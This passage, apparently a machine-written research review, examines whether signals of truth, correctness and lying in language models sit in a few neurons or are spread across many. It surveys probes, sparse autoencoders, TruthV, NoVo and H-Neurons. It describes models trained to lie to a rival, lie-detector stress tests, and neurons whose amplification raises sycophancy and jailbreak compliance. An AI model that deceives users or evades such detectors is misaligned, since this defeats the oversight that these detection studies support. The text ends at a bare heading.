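# Is honesty-related information in language models sparse or distributed?

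## What the signal is and the different ways it can be sparse

A language model's internal activity often differs between true and false statements, right and wrong answers, and honest and lying replies. Researchers disagree about how much of the network carries this difference. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, found it in a sparse subset of very small components. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, interpreted their results as more consistent with a partly distributed representation.

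"Honesty-related signal" is a convenient name for all of this varied activity. Liu and colleagues looked at which components responded differently to correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Moustafa and colleagues compared honest with deceptive replies, using directions and learned features instead of components. So some of the disagreement comes from what each group measured and what it meant by "sparse", and only the rest is about how language models work.

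### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

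where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the layer's attention block and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention block consists of parallel units, the attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 1,024 of them.

The MLP works on each token separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, by the count of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Each hidden unit of the layer, or neuron, computes a single number from the residual stream, its activation kᵢ. Each neuron also has a value vector vᵢ, which training fixes once and for all. The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation:

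m = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢ

In recent models the activation is a product, kᵢ = f(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h), where h is the vector that the MLP reads, gᵢ and uᵢ are the neuron's learned input weights, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Changing the text changes kᵢ but not the value vector vᵢ. When Liu and colleagues rank value vectors by how their activations respond to an answer, they are in effect ranking neurons.

Single neurons are more likely to be meaningful units than single coordinates of the residual stream. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so its computation depends on those particular axes. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no comparable dependence on its axes.

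### Reading the signal and testing whether the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each coordinate by a weight and add up the products. The weights therefore define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score is the dot product of the activations with that direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), an early study of truth directions, uses a very simple method to find one, subtracting the average activation over false statements from the average over true statements.

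The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0. A probe that scores far below 0.5 ranks cases backwards, but it has still picked up information, because reversing its sign turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

A probe can detect a property that plays no part in the model's behavior, so researchers test for a causal role by intervening while the model runs. Ablation switches off a component or removes a direction. Zero-ablation sets an activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which keeps the network closer to its ordinary range. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, zeroed 12 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model then lied on instruction only as often as it errs when asked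 plainly. Patching copies activations from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied single residual-stream vectors from that run into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Some copies pushed the model's verdict from FALSE towards TRUE, including copies from the end of the statement, around its closing punctuation, rather than from the city names.

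*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about an internal feature into six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can recover information about the feature. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher has in mind, and the sixth is that an account of the feature predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to. A good probe score supports a claim near the bottom of this scale.

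Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address this by expressing an activation vector x as a few active features from a large learned set. An SAE is a second network that computes feature activations f = g(W(x − b) + c), most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, one for each active feature. The SAE that Moustafa and colleagues applied to one layer of Google's Gemma-2-27B has 131,072 features.

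### True statements, right answers and lies

Studies of honesty-related signals put different labels on their data. The clearest way to separate them comes from Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, who distinguish the ground truth, the model's belief (what it answers, consistently, under no pressure) and the statement it makes. A model is inaccurate when its belief departs from the ground truth. It lies when its statement departs from its belief and it means the listener to accept the statement. Suppose that someone asks for the capital of Australia:

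| The model represents as true | The model says | The statement is | The model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | true | honest |
| Sydney | Sydney | false | honest but mistaken (a hallucination) |
| Canberra | Sydney | false | lying |
| Sydney | Canberra, meaning to mislead | true | lying |

A detector of false statements should respond whenever the model outputs "Sydney". A lie detector should not respond when "Sydney" is an honest mistake, but it should respond to a failed deception that happens to be true. A signal that tracks what the model represents as true would miss the honest mistake, because in that case the model represents the wrong answer as true. The internal sign of a hallucination is probably something else, such as uncertainty about the answer.

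These quantities differ in practice as well as by definition. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

Each study has to define its labels. Marks and Tegmark studied the truth of statements, using ones they wrote themselves, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", that a model very likely knows to be true or false. They explicitly distinguish this from answering questions correctly. Liu and colleagues studied the correctness of answers, but in their main experiments they appended each candidate answer to the question, so the model was given the answers rather than generating them. Huan and colleagues used replies the model generated. They count a wrong answer to a plain question as hallucination, and a wrong answer as a lie when the model knows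 the right one and the prompt gives it a reason to say something false.

Lying is the hardest of these to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field still lacks examples that researchers can confidently call deceptive or honest. Researchers also define lying differently. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a model as lying when it plays a flat-earther on request and denies that the Earth is round, because the statement contradicts what the default assistant would say. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role-play from their benchmark because it may not involve genuine deceit.

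A finding about one label may therefore fail for another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the truth of statements and got an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, one of which was lying to agree with a user. A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the label in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then offered a right answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", and a wrong one that followed it, "[11]". They tried eight earlier probes on tests like this, where truth conflicts with compliance, likelihood or a persona's stated belief, and each probe failed at least once.

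Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated the problem in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials cannot learn to tell them apart. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. On those rival trials, the ally-fitted probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which is almost perfectly backwards, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the model could copy the bit from the prompt. Even so, the second probe's score shows that the activations still contained the true bit, although the first probe's score suggested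 it was gone.

### Few components, few directions, few features

"Sparse" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a signal can be sparse in one of them and spread out in another.

A signal is sparse in components when a small share of the neurons, value vectors or attention heads carries it. Researchers test this by scoring units one at a time or by using a linear probe limited to at most k neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues call a k-sparse probe. When Liu and colleagues scored individual value vectors, most were no better than chance at picking the right answer but a minority did clearly better, so their detector takes a vote among the best 0.1%.

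How sparse a computation looks in this sense depends on which units one counts. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces a Llama model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The set was about 100 times smaller when they counted neuron activations than when they counted coordinates of the MLP's output, although the output is a weighted sum of those activations. Their task is unrelated to honesty, but two studies of honesty in the same layer can also disagree about sparsity because they counted different units.

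A signal is low-dimensional when one direction, or a few, carries it, though each direction may involve every neuron. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and extracted the main axis along which a small model's activations differ within pairs. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, this axis alone gave an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.989 for an ordinary linear probe. On a mixture of two more difficult datasets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini takes the wider gap as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions there. But a linear probe also reduces each activation vector to one dot product, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean more dimensions. It does show that the largest axis of difference is a poor choice of axis once the facts are mixed. Counting dimensions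 requires removing directions one after another and checking whether a newly trained probe can still detect the signal, as erasure methods do.

Third, the signal can be sparse in SAE features, meaning that a handful of learned features carries it. Each feature is itself a direction, so it too may involve every neuron. Moustafa and colleagues trained the same set of probes on Gemma's raw activations and on its SAE features. Average AUROC across the probes was about equal on all four test sets, 0.66 against 0.67 on the easiest and 0.46 against 0.42 on the hardest. This shows that the SAE preserves whatever signal the probes could find, but not whether a few features carry it, because the comparison didn't limit the probes to a small number of features. The number of features also depends on the particular SAE, which may split one feature of the network into several, as Shi and colleagues note.

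### One direction across 4,096 neurons

A hypothetical example shows how much these meanings can differ. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each activation has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a true statement raises every activation by 1/16 compared with a false one.

The sum of n of these neurons is on average n/16 higher for true statements than for false ones, with noise of standard deviation √n. The shift is therefore √n/16 noise standard deviations, or 64/16 = 4 for all 4,096 neurons. The AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The difference between their scores, in units of the noise standard deviation, has mean √n/16 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(√n/(16√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

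| Neurons read | Shift, in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 41 (1%) | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 2,048 (half) | 2.83 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 (all) | 4.00 | 0.998 |

The signal is spread evenly across all the neurons but lies entirely along one direction, the one that weights them equally. Testing neurons one by one would reveal almost nothing, and selecting 1% of them would not help because any set of 41 is as informative as any other. Subtracting each activation vector's component along the equal-weight direction drops every probe to 0.5. An SAE feature pointing in that direction would capture the whole signal.

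Suppose instead that truth shifts one neuron by 4 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. The best linear probe again scores 0.998, and removing one direction again destroys the signal. Only tests on individual neurons can distinguish the two layers, because the layers differ only by a rotation of the axes. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example of this, in which two features that each have their own neuron are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, and no information is lost.

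### Sufficient and exclusive subsets

When a small set of units carries the signal well, the units outside it may carry it too. A subset is sufficient if a probe can read the signal from it, and exclusive if no probe can read the signal from the units outside it. In the layer of 4,096 neurons with the evenly spread shift, a probe on any half of the neurons reaches an AUROC of 0.98, so every half is sufficient and none is exclusive. The AUROC would not fall below 0.60 until 4,064 neurons were discarded, leaving 32.

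*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) reports that fewer than 300 neurons are enough to match full performance at tagging parts of speech, and treats all the others as "redundant or irrelevant" for the task. A redundant neuron carries a signal that is also available elsewhere, while an irrelevant one carries no signal. Searching for the smallest sufficient set of neurons doesn't show which of the others are redundant and which are irrelevant.

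Arora and colleagues use two tests to determine whether a set of units is sufficient for a behaviour and whether it is also necessary. These tests measure what the model does, not what can be read from its units. For faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the set and check whether the behaviour survives. For completeness, they ablate the set itself and check whether the behaviour disappears. If a set passes only the faithfulness test, units outside it can also produce the behaviour.

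Liu and colleagues search for sufficient subsets by ranking units by how well each predicts a label, and their results suggest that the subsets they found are not the only ones. They selected one set of value vectors whose activations are highest for the right answer and another whose activations are lowest for it. The two sets should overlap little, since no activation can be both highest and lowest among the same answers. On Gemma-2-2B, the first set reached an average accuracy of 70.33% and the second reached 70.25%.

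## MLP value vectors that track correct answers

Liu and colleagues make the most direct case that the signal, here the difference between right and wrong answers, is sparse in components. Their detector, TruthV, uses no trained classifier. It takes one activation from each of a few hundred value vectors and uses them to vote on which of several candidate answers is right.

### How TruthV picks an answer

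TruthV appends each candidate answer to the question, runs the model on each combined text and records every neuron's activation at the last token. A neuron's score is the share of N labelled questions on which the right answer produces its highest activation:

score = (1/N) Σ_q [argmaxₐ k(q, a) = a*(q)]

Here k(q, a) is the activation on question q with candidate a, and a*(q) is the right answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two sides match and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues call this the argmax pattern. They also compute a score for the argmin pattern, which counts how often the right answer produces the lowest activation. TruthV keeps the 0.1% of value vectors that score best on one of the patterns. On a new question, each of these vectors adds one vote for the candidate that gives it the highest activation (or the lowest, under argmin), and TruthV picks the candidate with the most votes.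 In the main experiments, the scores come from only 30 labelled questions per dataset.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that an MLP layer works like a memory. On this view, a neuron's input weights match a pattern in the text, and its value vector represents the tokens likely to come next. Building on this, Liu and colleagues asked whether some value vectors also respond to the correctness of a whole answer.

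In the models tested, the argmax and argmin patterns differ only by a sign convention. A neuron's activation, f(g·h)(u·h), scales its value vector v, so reversing the signs of both u and v reverses the activation but leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. A neuron whose activation was highest for the right answer would then have its lowest activation for that answer. This explains why Liu and colleagues found the two patterns in the same layers and with nearly the same accuracy.

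### Results against attention heads and likelihood

*NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is a close predecessor of TruthV that uses attention heads. It measures the length (the L2 norm) of each head's output vector at the last token and tests the same two rules, argmax and argmin, on 30 questions. It keeps the more accurate rule for each head, discards heads below the 85th percentile of accuracy, and combines the remaining heads' choices by vote. NoVo raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 53.86% to 78.09%.

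The 53.86% comes from the standard baseline, log-likelihood, which picks the candidate whose tokens have the highest probability under the model. Liu and colleagues compared all three methods on ten multiple-choice datasets, where guessing would average 29.08%.

| Model (instruction- or chat-tuned where available) | Log-likelihood | NoVo | TruthV (argmax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.25 | 61.67 | 70.33 |
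| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.62 | 52.27 | 58.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.98 | 63.26 | 70.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.69 | 57.82 | 65.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.32 | 60.38 | 70.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.05 | 71.93 | 78.36 |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.18 | 62.78 | 70.23 |

TruthV beats NoVo by 5 to 10 points on every model. On Gemma-2-2B, it loses on only one dataset, CommonsenseQA 2.0, which has two choices per question. TruthV scores 56.55% there, and log-likelihood scores 58.84%.

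Ho and colleagues had earlier tried norms taken over whole MLP representations, which scored only 47% to 48% on TruthfulQA with Mistral, about 30 points below the heads. In light of these results, the low scores more likely reflect a coarse measure than a weak signal in the MLP layers, because the norm lumps together thousands of neurons, most of which respond weakly or not at all to correctness.

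### A few hundred voters

The evidence for sparsity comes from a separate analysis. Liu and colleagues scored every value vector on full training sets, and a small minority clearly beat guessing. These sets are too large for a vector to score far above guessing by luck. For example, QASC has 8,134 training questions about science, each with eight choices. Random guessing averages 12.5% on them, and the best of 350,000 random attempts at the whole set would score only about 14%. The best vectors are all in the middle and final layers.

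TruthV's 0.1% share amounts to about 352 value vectors in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 11,008 each, or 352,256. NoVo uses a much larger share of the attention heads, but there are only 1,024 of them. On eight datasets for which Ho and colleagues break down the heads used in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the totals range from 183 to 261. Both detectors therefore reduce each candidate answer to a few hundred numbers, although each head norm summarises 128 coordinates, while a value vector's activation is a single coordinate. TruthV's percentage is so low largely because a model of this size has over 300 times as many MLP neurons as heads.

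Liu and colleagues varied the share of voters from 0.01% to 1%. Accuracy rose quickly, peaked at around 0.1% and then fell slowly. They suggest that a very small set is too closely fitted to the 30 questions that selected it, and a rough calculation supports them. If every value vector in Llama-2-7B guessed independently on 30 two-choice questions, about 250 of them would still get at least 24 right. Some of the top-ranked vectors probably owe their rank to this kind of luck, and a small electorate has few good voters to outweigh them. Llama-3.2-3B seems to have suffered most. Selecting its voters on the full training sets instead of 30 questions raised its accuracy on QASC from 50.11% to 71.60%, whereas Gemma-2-2B gained less than a point. (The full-data runs also used the best share of voters for each dataset, which flatters them a little.)

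They attribute the slow decline to the unrelated vectors that a larger share brings in. Votes from these vectors scatter across the candidates, so they add noise without favouring any particular wrong answer. But the noise should not be negligible. Going from 0.1% to 1% in Llama-2-7B adds about 3,170 vectors to the original 352. Suppose the original vectors split 60% to 40% on a two-choice question, a lead of about 70 votes. If the added vectors all voted at random, the difference between their two vote totals would have a standard deviation of 56, enough to overturn the result on about one such question in ten. A smaller loss than that would mean either that the original leads are usually wider or that many of the added vectors also carry some of the signal. The second possibility matters more here because the signal would then extend well beyond the best 0.1%.

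The voters' contributions also overlap. Pooling the argmax and argmin sets was only slightly better than using either alone. Ho and colleagues compared which questions each head got wrong and found that adding heads helped most when their errors differed. Accuracy levelled off after about 240 voters. The best of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 69.77% on TruthfulQA, about eight points below the vote's 78.09% and well above the median head's 35.86%. That head was identified by its results on the test questions, so its score is somewhat inflated.

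### Why only comparisons within a question work

TruthV compares a value vector's activation across the candidate answers to a question, regardless of how high the activation is in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues tested whether a fixed threshold would work instead, using PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. They pooled the most accurate value vector's activations over all the questions and found that the distributions for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. The question seems to set the general level of the activation, and the answer then moves it slightly up or down.

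For example, a neuron's activation might be 2.1 for the right answer and 1.8 for the wrong one on one question, and 0.4 and 0.1 on another. Picking the answer with the higher activation gives the right answer to both questions. But no single threshold classifies more than three of the four activations correctly, because the wrong answer to the first question has a higher activation than the right answer to the second.

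So the method needs a set of candidate answers to compare, and Ho and colleagues state the same limitation for NoVo. Neither method can score a statement on its own, which is what a monitor usually has to do.

A trained probe can have the reverse weakness. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a linear probe that scores reasoning models' answers for correctness. Its overall AUROC was good, mostly because it could tell questions the model knows from questions it does not. When it ranked several answers to the same question, its AUROC fell to 0.650 for a Qwen model and 0.637 for a Ministral model, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. This task differs in difficulty from TruthV's, since the probe had to choose among answers the model itself had produced, while most of TruthV's wrong answers come from the datasets. Still, judging correctness from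 a model's activations involves at least two abilities, recognizing which questions the model knows and picking the right answer to a given question, and a component that is good for one may be useless for the other.

### What the selected vectors respond to

A value vector that represents truth might promote tokens related to it. Liu and colleagues took the most accurate vector for each dataset and multiplied it by the model's output embeddings to find the tokens it promotes most. The top ten tokens had no evident connection to truth, and the selected vectors did not form clusters in a two-dimensional map. This is weak evidence against a shared meaning, because the same token test found no recognisable concept for about half of the value vectors in GPT-2, an older model. But accuracy on labelled questions remains the only reason to connect these vectors with truth.

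The vectors' accuracy could also come from cues other than the facts in the text. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced every noun and proper noun with the same placeholder, which removes most of the facts but keeps the sentence structure. Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy fell from 70.33% to 43.57%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the vectors rely mainly on content, which is clearly right for QASC, where accuracy fell from 73.97% to 16.85%, close to chance. On CICERO v2, a set of questions about dialogues, accuracy fell only from 77.87% to 63.65%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The verbs and adjectives left in the text may explain some of the remaining accuracy, but much of what the vectors pick up there could be length or phrasing.

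Some of the datasets also test things that are only loosely a matter of truth. SWAG and HellaSwag ask for the most plausible continuation of a scene. Adversarial GLUE includes tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence and spotting duplicate questions, and TruthV does well there too, averaging 71.90% with Gemma-2-2B against 55.21% for NoVo. A neuron that responds to how well an answer fits its question would succeed at all of these tasks without representing whether anything is true.

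Liu and colleagues also selected vectors on one dataset and tested them on another. The results for Gemma-2-2B, in percent, show both a common part and a part that is specific to each dataset:

| Tested on | Guessing | Own vectors | Best from another dataset | Worst from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | 12.5 | 74.73 | 73.43 (CosmosQA) | 55.29 (CICERO v2) |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 81.01 | 81.45 (CosmosQA) | 75.46 (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
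| CosmosQA | 25.0 | 72.50 | 68.51 (QASC) | 61.57 (CICERO v2) |
| CICERO v1 | 20.0 | 65.14 | 61.72 (CICERO v2) | 42.82 (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
| CICERO v2 | 25.0 | 79.54 | 73.95 (CICERO v1) | 57.77 (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |

Every transferred set beats guessing, some by a wide margin. One of the largest drops is on QASC, where accuracy falls from 74.73% to 55.29% with vectors selected on CICERO v2, the dataset where the masking test left the most accuracy intact. Ho and colleagues ran the same kind of test with attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Heads selected on CICERO v2 were again the worst choice for QASC, reaching 49.14% compared with 67.60% for heads selected on QASC itself. Since the pattern appears in a different model and a different kind of component, the cause is probably something about CICERO v2 rather than value vectors.

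Both methods also read the last token, which is often a full stop. Deleting the final full stop cut NoVo's accuracy by 25 points on TruthfulQA and 35 points on QASC, but made no difference on PIQA. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiments also suggested that information about a statement accumulates at its closing punctuation. TruthV may depend on the final punctuation too, so a ranking of neurons at this token may not hold at other positions.

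### What ranking neurons one by one leaves open

TruthV's results show that a small set of value vectors is enough to pick correct answers well above chance. Liu and colleagues did not discard the selected vectors and try to read the signal from the rest, so it is unknown whether other vectors also carry it.

Low individual scores don't show whether the signal is sparse or distributed, because neurons that each score near chance can carry a strong signal together, as in the hypothetical layer of 4,096 neurons. Real neurons make many of the same errors, which weakens the effect, but a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the near-chance majority could hold much of the signal.

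There is some evidence that the weaker attention heads help. Ho and colleagues tried a version of NoVo that keeps every head that does better than guessing and weights each head's vote by its accuracy. This version did better than the selected heads in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, but it also used the full training set instead of 30 questions, so more data may account for part of the gain.

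NoVo is evidence that the value vectors are not the only components that track correct answers, because it identifies them from attention heads alone, though less accurately than TruthV. But this doesn't show that the heads are an independent source, because heads in later layers read from a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier MLP layers, and they may only pass the signal on. Combining the two detectors' scores gave lower accuracy than TruthV alone. This would happen if NoVo's signal were a noisier copy of TruthV's, but also if the two signals conflicted.

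*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also selects among candidate answers, but it uses a direction in the model's hidden states instead of MLP value vectors. It reports beating log-probability scoring by up to 32 points on factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. This is compatible with TruthV's finding, since a direction can draw on many neurons or few, but it means that good answer selection doesn't prove the underlying signal is concentrated in a few components.

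A comparison with a dense probe, trained on all the neurons or on the residual stream, would have made TruthV's case for sparsity much stronger by showing how much of the available signal the chosen 0.1% captures. Liu and colleagues compare TruthV only with methods that need no training, arguing that probes need more labels and generalise poorly. That makes sense for choosing a practical detector, but it leaves the total amount of signal unknown.

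The other missing comparison is with value vectors picked at random. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) show why it matters in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They ranked the coordinates of word representations in multilingual BERT, an early language model, by how much each revealed about grammar, then trained classifiers on the top-ranked ones. In about half of 156 test settings, one classifier did better with a random or even reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking. High accuracy from the chosen units may therefore reflect the method used to read them rather than which units were chosen. They also found that a simple ranking by differences in average activation, which like TruthV's involves no probe, was better than two probe-based rankings at finding coordinates the model uses. TruthV's ranking might share that advantage, but Liu and colleagues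 did not test this by switching off any of the vectors.

Later work on neurons that predict hallucination did include random sets. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) found that random neurons rivalled selected ones in large sets, and that selection helped mainly in very small sets. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that selection stopped helping at about 300 neurons, which is close to the number of vectors that vote in TruthV on Llama-2-7B. Both groups trained a probe on the random neurons, which gives each neuron its own weight and sign. TruthV's vote is unweighted, so random vectors would probably do worse in it. A fair control would at least have to choose between argmax and argmin for each vector.

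## Hallucination neurons and the attempts to confirm them

A second claim of sparsity concerns hallucination. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer to a factual question is wrong. Unlike the work on TruthV, the study also changed these neurons' activations while the model ran, and found that stronger activations made the model more likely to accept false premises and harmful requests. Several groups have since rerun or extended the study. They agree that a small set of neurons can be used to detect wrong answers, but their results give little reason to think that only those neurons carry the signal.

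### How Gao and colleagues chose the neurons

The label here is whether the model's own answer is right or wrong. Gao and colleagues took general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that state the answer, such as a name or date, so that they could treat filler like "The answer is" separately.

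Next they measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. With m = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢ as before, the measure, CETT, is

CETTᵢ = |kᵢ|·‖vᵢ‖ / ‖m‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron scores high when it adds a long vector compared with what the whole layer adds. CETT ignores the sign of the activation, which TruthV relies on, so the two methods may well pick different neurons. Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens of the response.

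A logistic regression then gives each neuron a weight θᵢ and turns the weighted sum of the averages into a probability of hallucination. Only the averages from the answer tokens of wrong answers count as positive examples. The answer tokens of right answers and the filler tokens of all responses count as negative, so a neuron that is active whenever the model states any answer earns no weight. The fit minimises

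−log-likelihood + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

The second term, the L1 penalty, penalizes every non-zero weight, and at the minimum most weights are exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. They make up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand of the neurons in the six models tested.

The size of λ determines how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons switched off. Switching off many neurons tends to damage a model, so the second term favours small sets. Some of the sparsity therefore comes from how they tuned λ.

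The filtering also means that the question alone determines the label, because a question enters the training set only if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would therefore predict hallucination just as well as one that responds to a wrong answer. The tests can't distinguish the two either, because they use one answer per question.

### What random neurons can do

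Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions, on web questions (NQ-Open), on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes an invented medicine. As a control, they trained classifiers on equally many neurons picked at random. Three of the six models show the range of results, in percent:

| Model | Neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
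|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | H-Neurons (0.35‰) | 78.4 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| | Random | 61.7 | 56.1 | 59.4 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | H-Neurons (0.02‰) | 70.1 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 43.1 |
| | Random | 56.1 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | H-Neurons (0.01‰) | 82.7 | 67.2 | 74.3 | 96.7 |
| | Random | 68.4 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 69.6 |

The H-Neurons detect hallucinations clearly better than the random neurons, usually by more than ten points. But the random neurons still reach 56.1% to 68.4% on TriviaQA across all six models, where guessing would give 50%. Their gain over guessing is between 30% and 56% of the H-Neurons' gain. In Llama-3.3-70B, the random set has only about 23 of some 2.3 million neurons. A random set that small will almost never include an H-Neuron, so its accuracy must come from neurons that the L1 penalty discarded. The H-Neurons are therefore sufficient for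 moderately good detection, but they are not the only neurons that carry useful information.

Gao and colleagues compared selected neurons with random ones only in very small sets of equal size. Vankadaru and colleagues varied the set size, using four models' answers to medical questions and neurons from a single layer. Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC was between 0.763 and 0.859 depending on the model, within 0.007 of the best selected set. This was also higher than the AUROC with the whole layer of 11,008 or 14,336 neurons, probably because a probe with that many weights fits noise in its training data. Most of Gao and colleagues' sets are small enough for selection to matter, so the two studies don't conflict.

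The one clear failure was on invented entities, where Llama-3.1-8B's classifier scored 43.1%, worse than guessing and worse than a classifier using random neurons. The same method scored over 90% with three other models. Llama-3.1-8B had only about nine H-Neurons, so a change in how two or three of them respond to invented names could reverse the result.

### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what the H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 during each run. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off and 1 leaves them unchanged. They then measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance:

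- answering a question with a false premise (for example, about the feathers of cats);
- adopting false information given in the prompt;
- abandoning a right answer when the user says "I don't think that's right";
- carrying out a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safety training.

All four generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. Some curves dipped at intermediate factors, and Gemma-3-4B gave in to users less often at the highest factors. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. They see hallucination as one result of this tendency, because a model that invents an answer is also giving the user what they asked for.

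The study selected neurons that predicted wrong answers, but it measured compliance when it intervened on them. A model that repeats a false claim from its prompt may be wrong, gullible or simply following instructions.

*Current results* (2026), an independent replication on Hugo Nguyen's project site, supports part of the finding. It identified 38 H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B that detected wrong answers with 76.5% accuracy on questions outside the training set. Scaling their activations raised the model's acceptance of false information in the prompt by 2.09 points per unit. Scaling random sets of 38 neurons raised it by only 0.02, so the effect depends on which neurons are scaled. However, the whole change came from 138 of the 1,000 test items. The model always gave the compliant answer on 600 of the others and never gave it on the remaining 262.

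The jailbreak result replicated less well. Gao and colleagues cut responses off at 256 tokens, and the replication at first did the same. *Progress — March 16–25*, an earlier page from the same project, describes how the model often gave the harmful content only after a long disclaimer, so the cut-off hid it. Amplifying the neurons shortened the disclaimers, so more of the harmful content fell within the limit. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the share of harmful responses rose only from 30.4% to 33.4% between factors 0 and 3, and the confidence interval included no change. A later analysis of the same prompts found a clear increase under one scoring scheme and an uncertain one under another.

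### Whether the neurons predate instruction tuning

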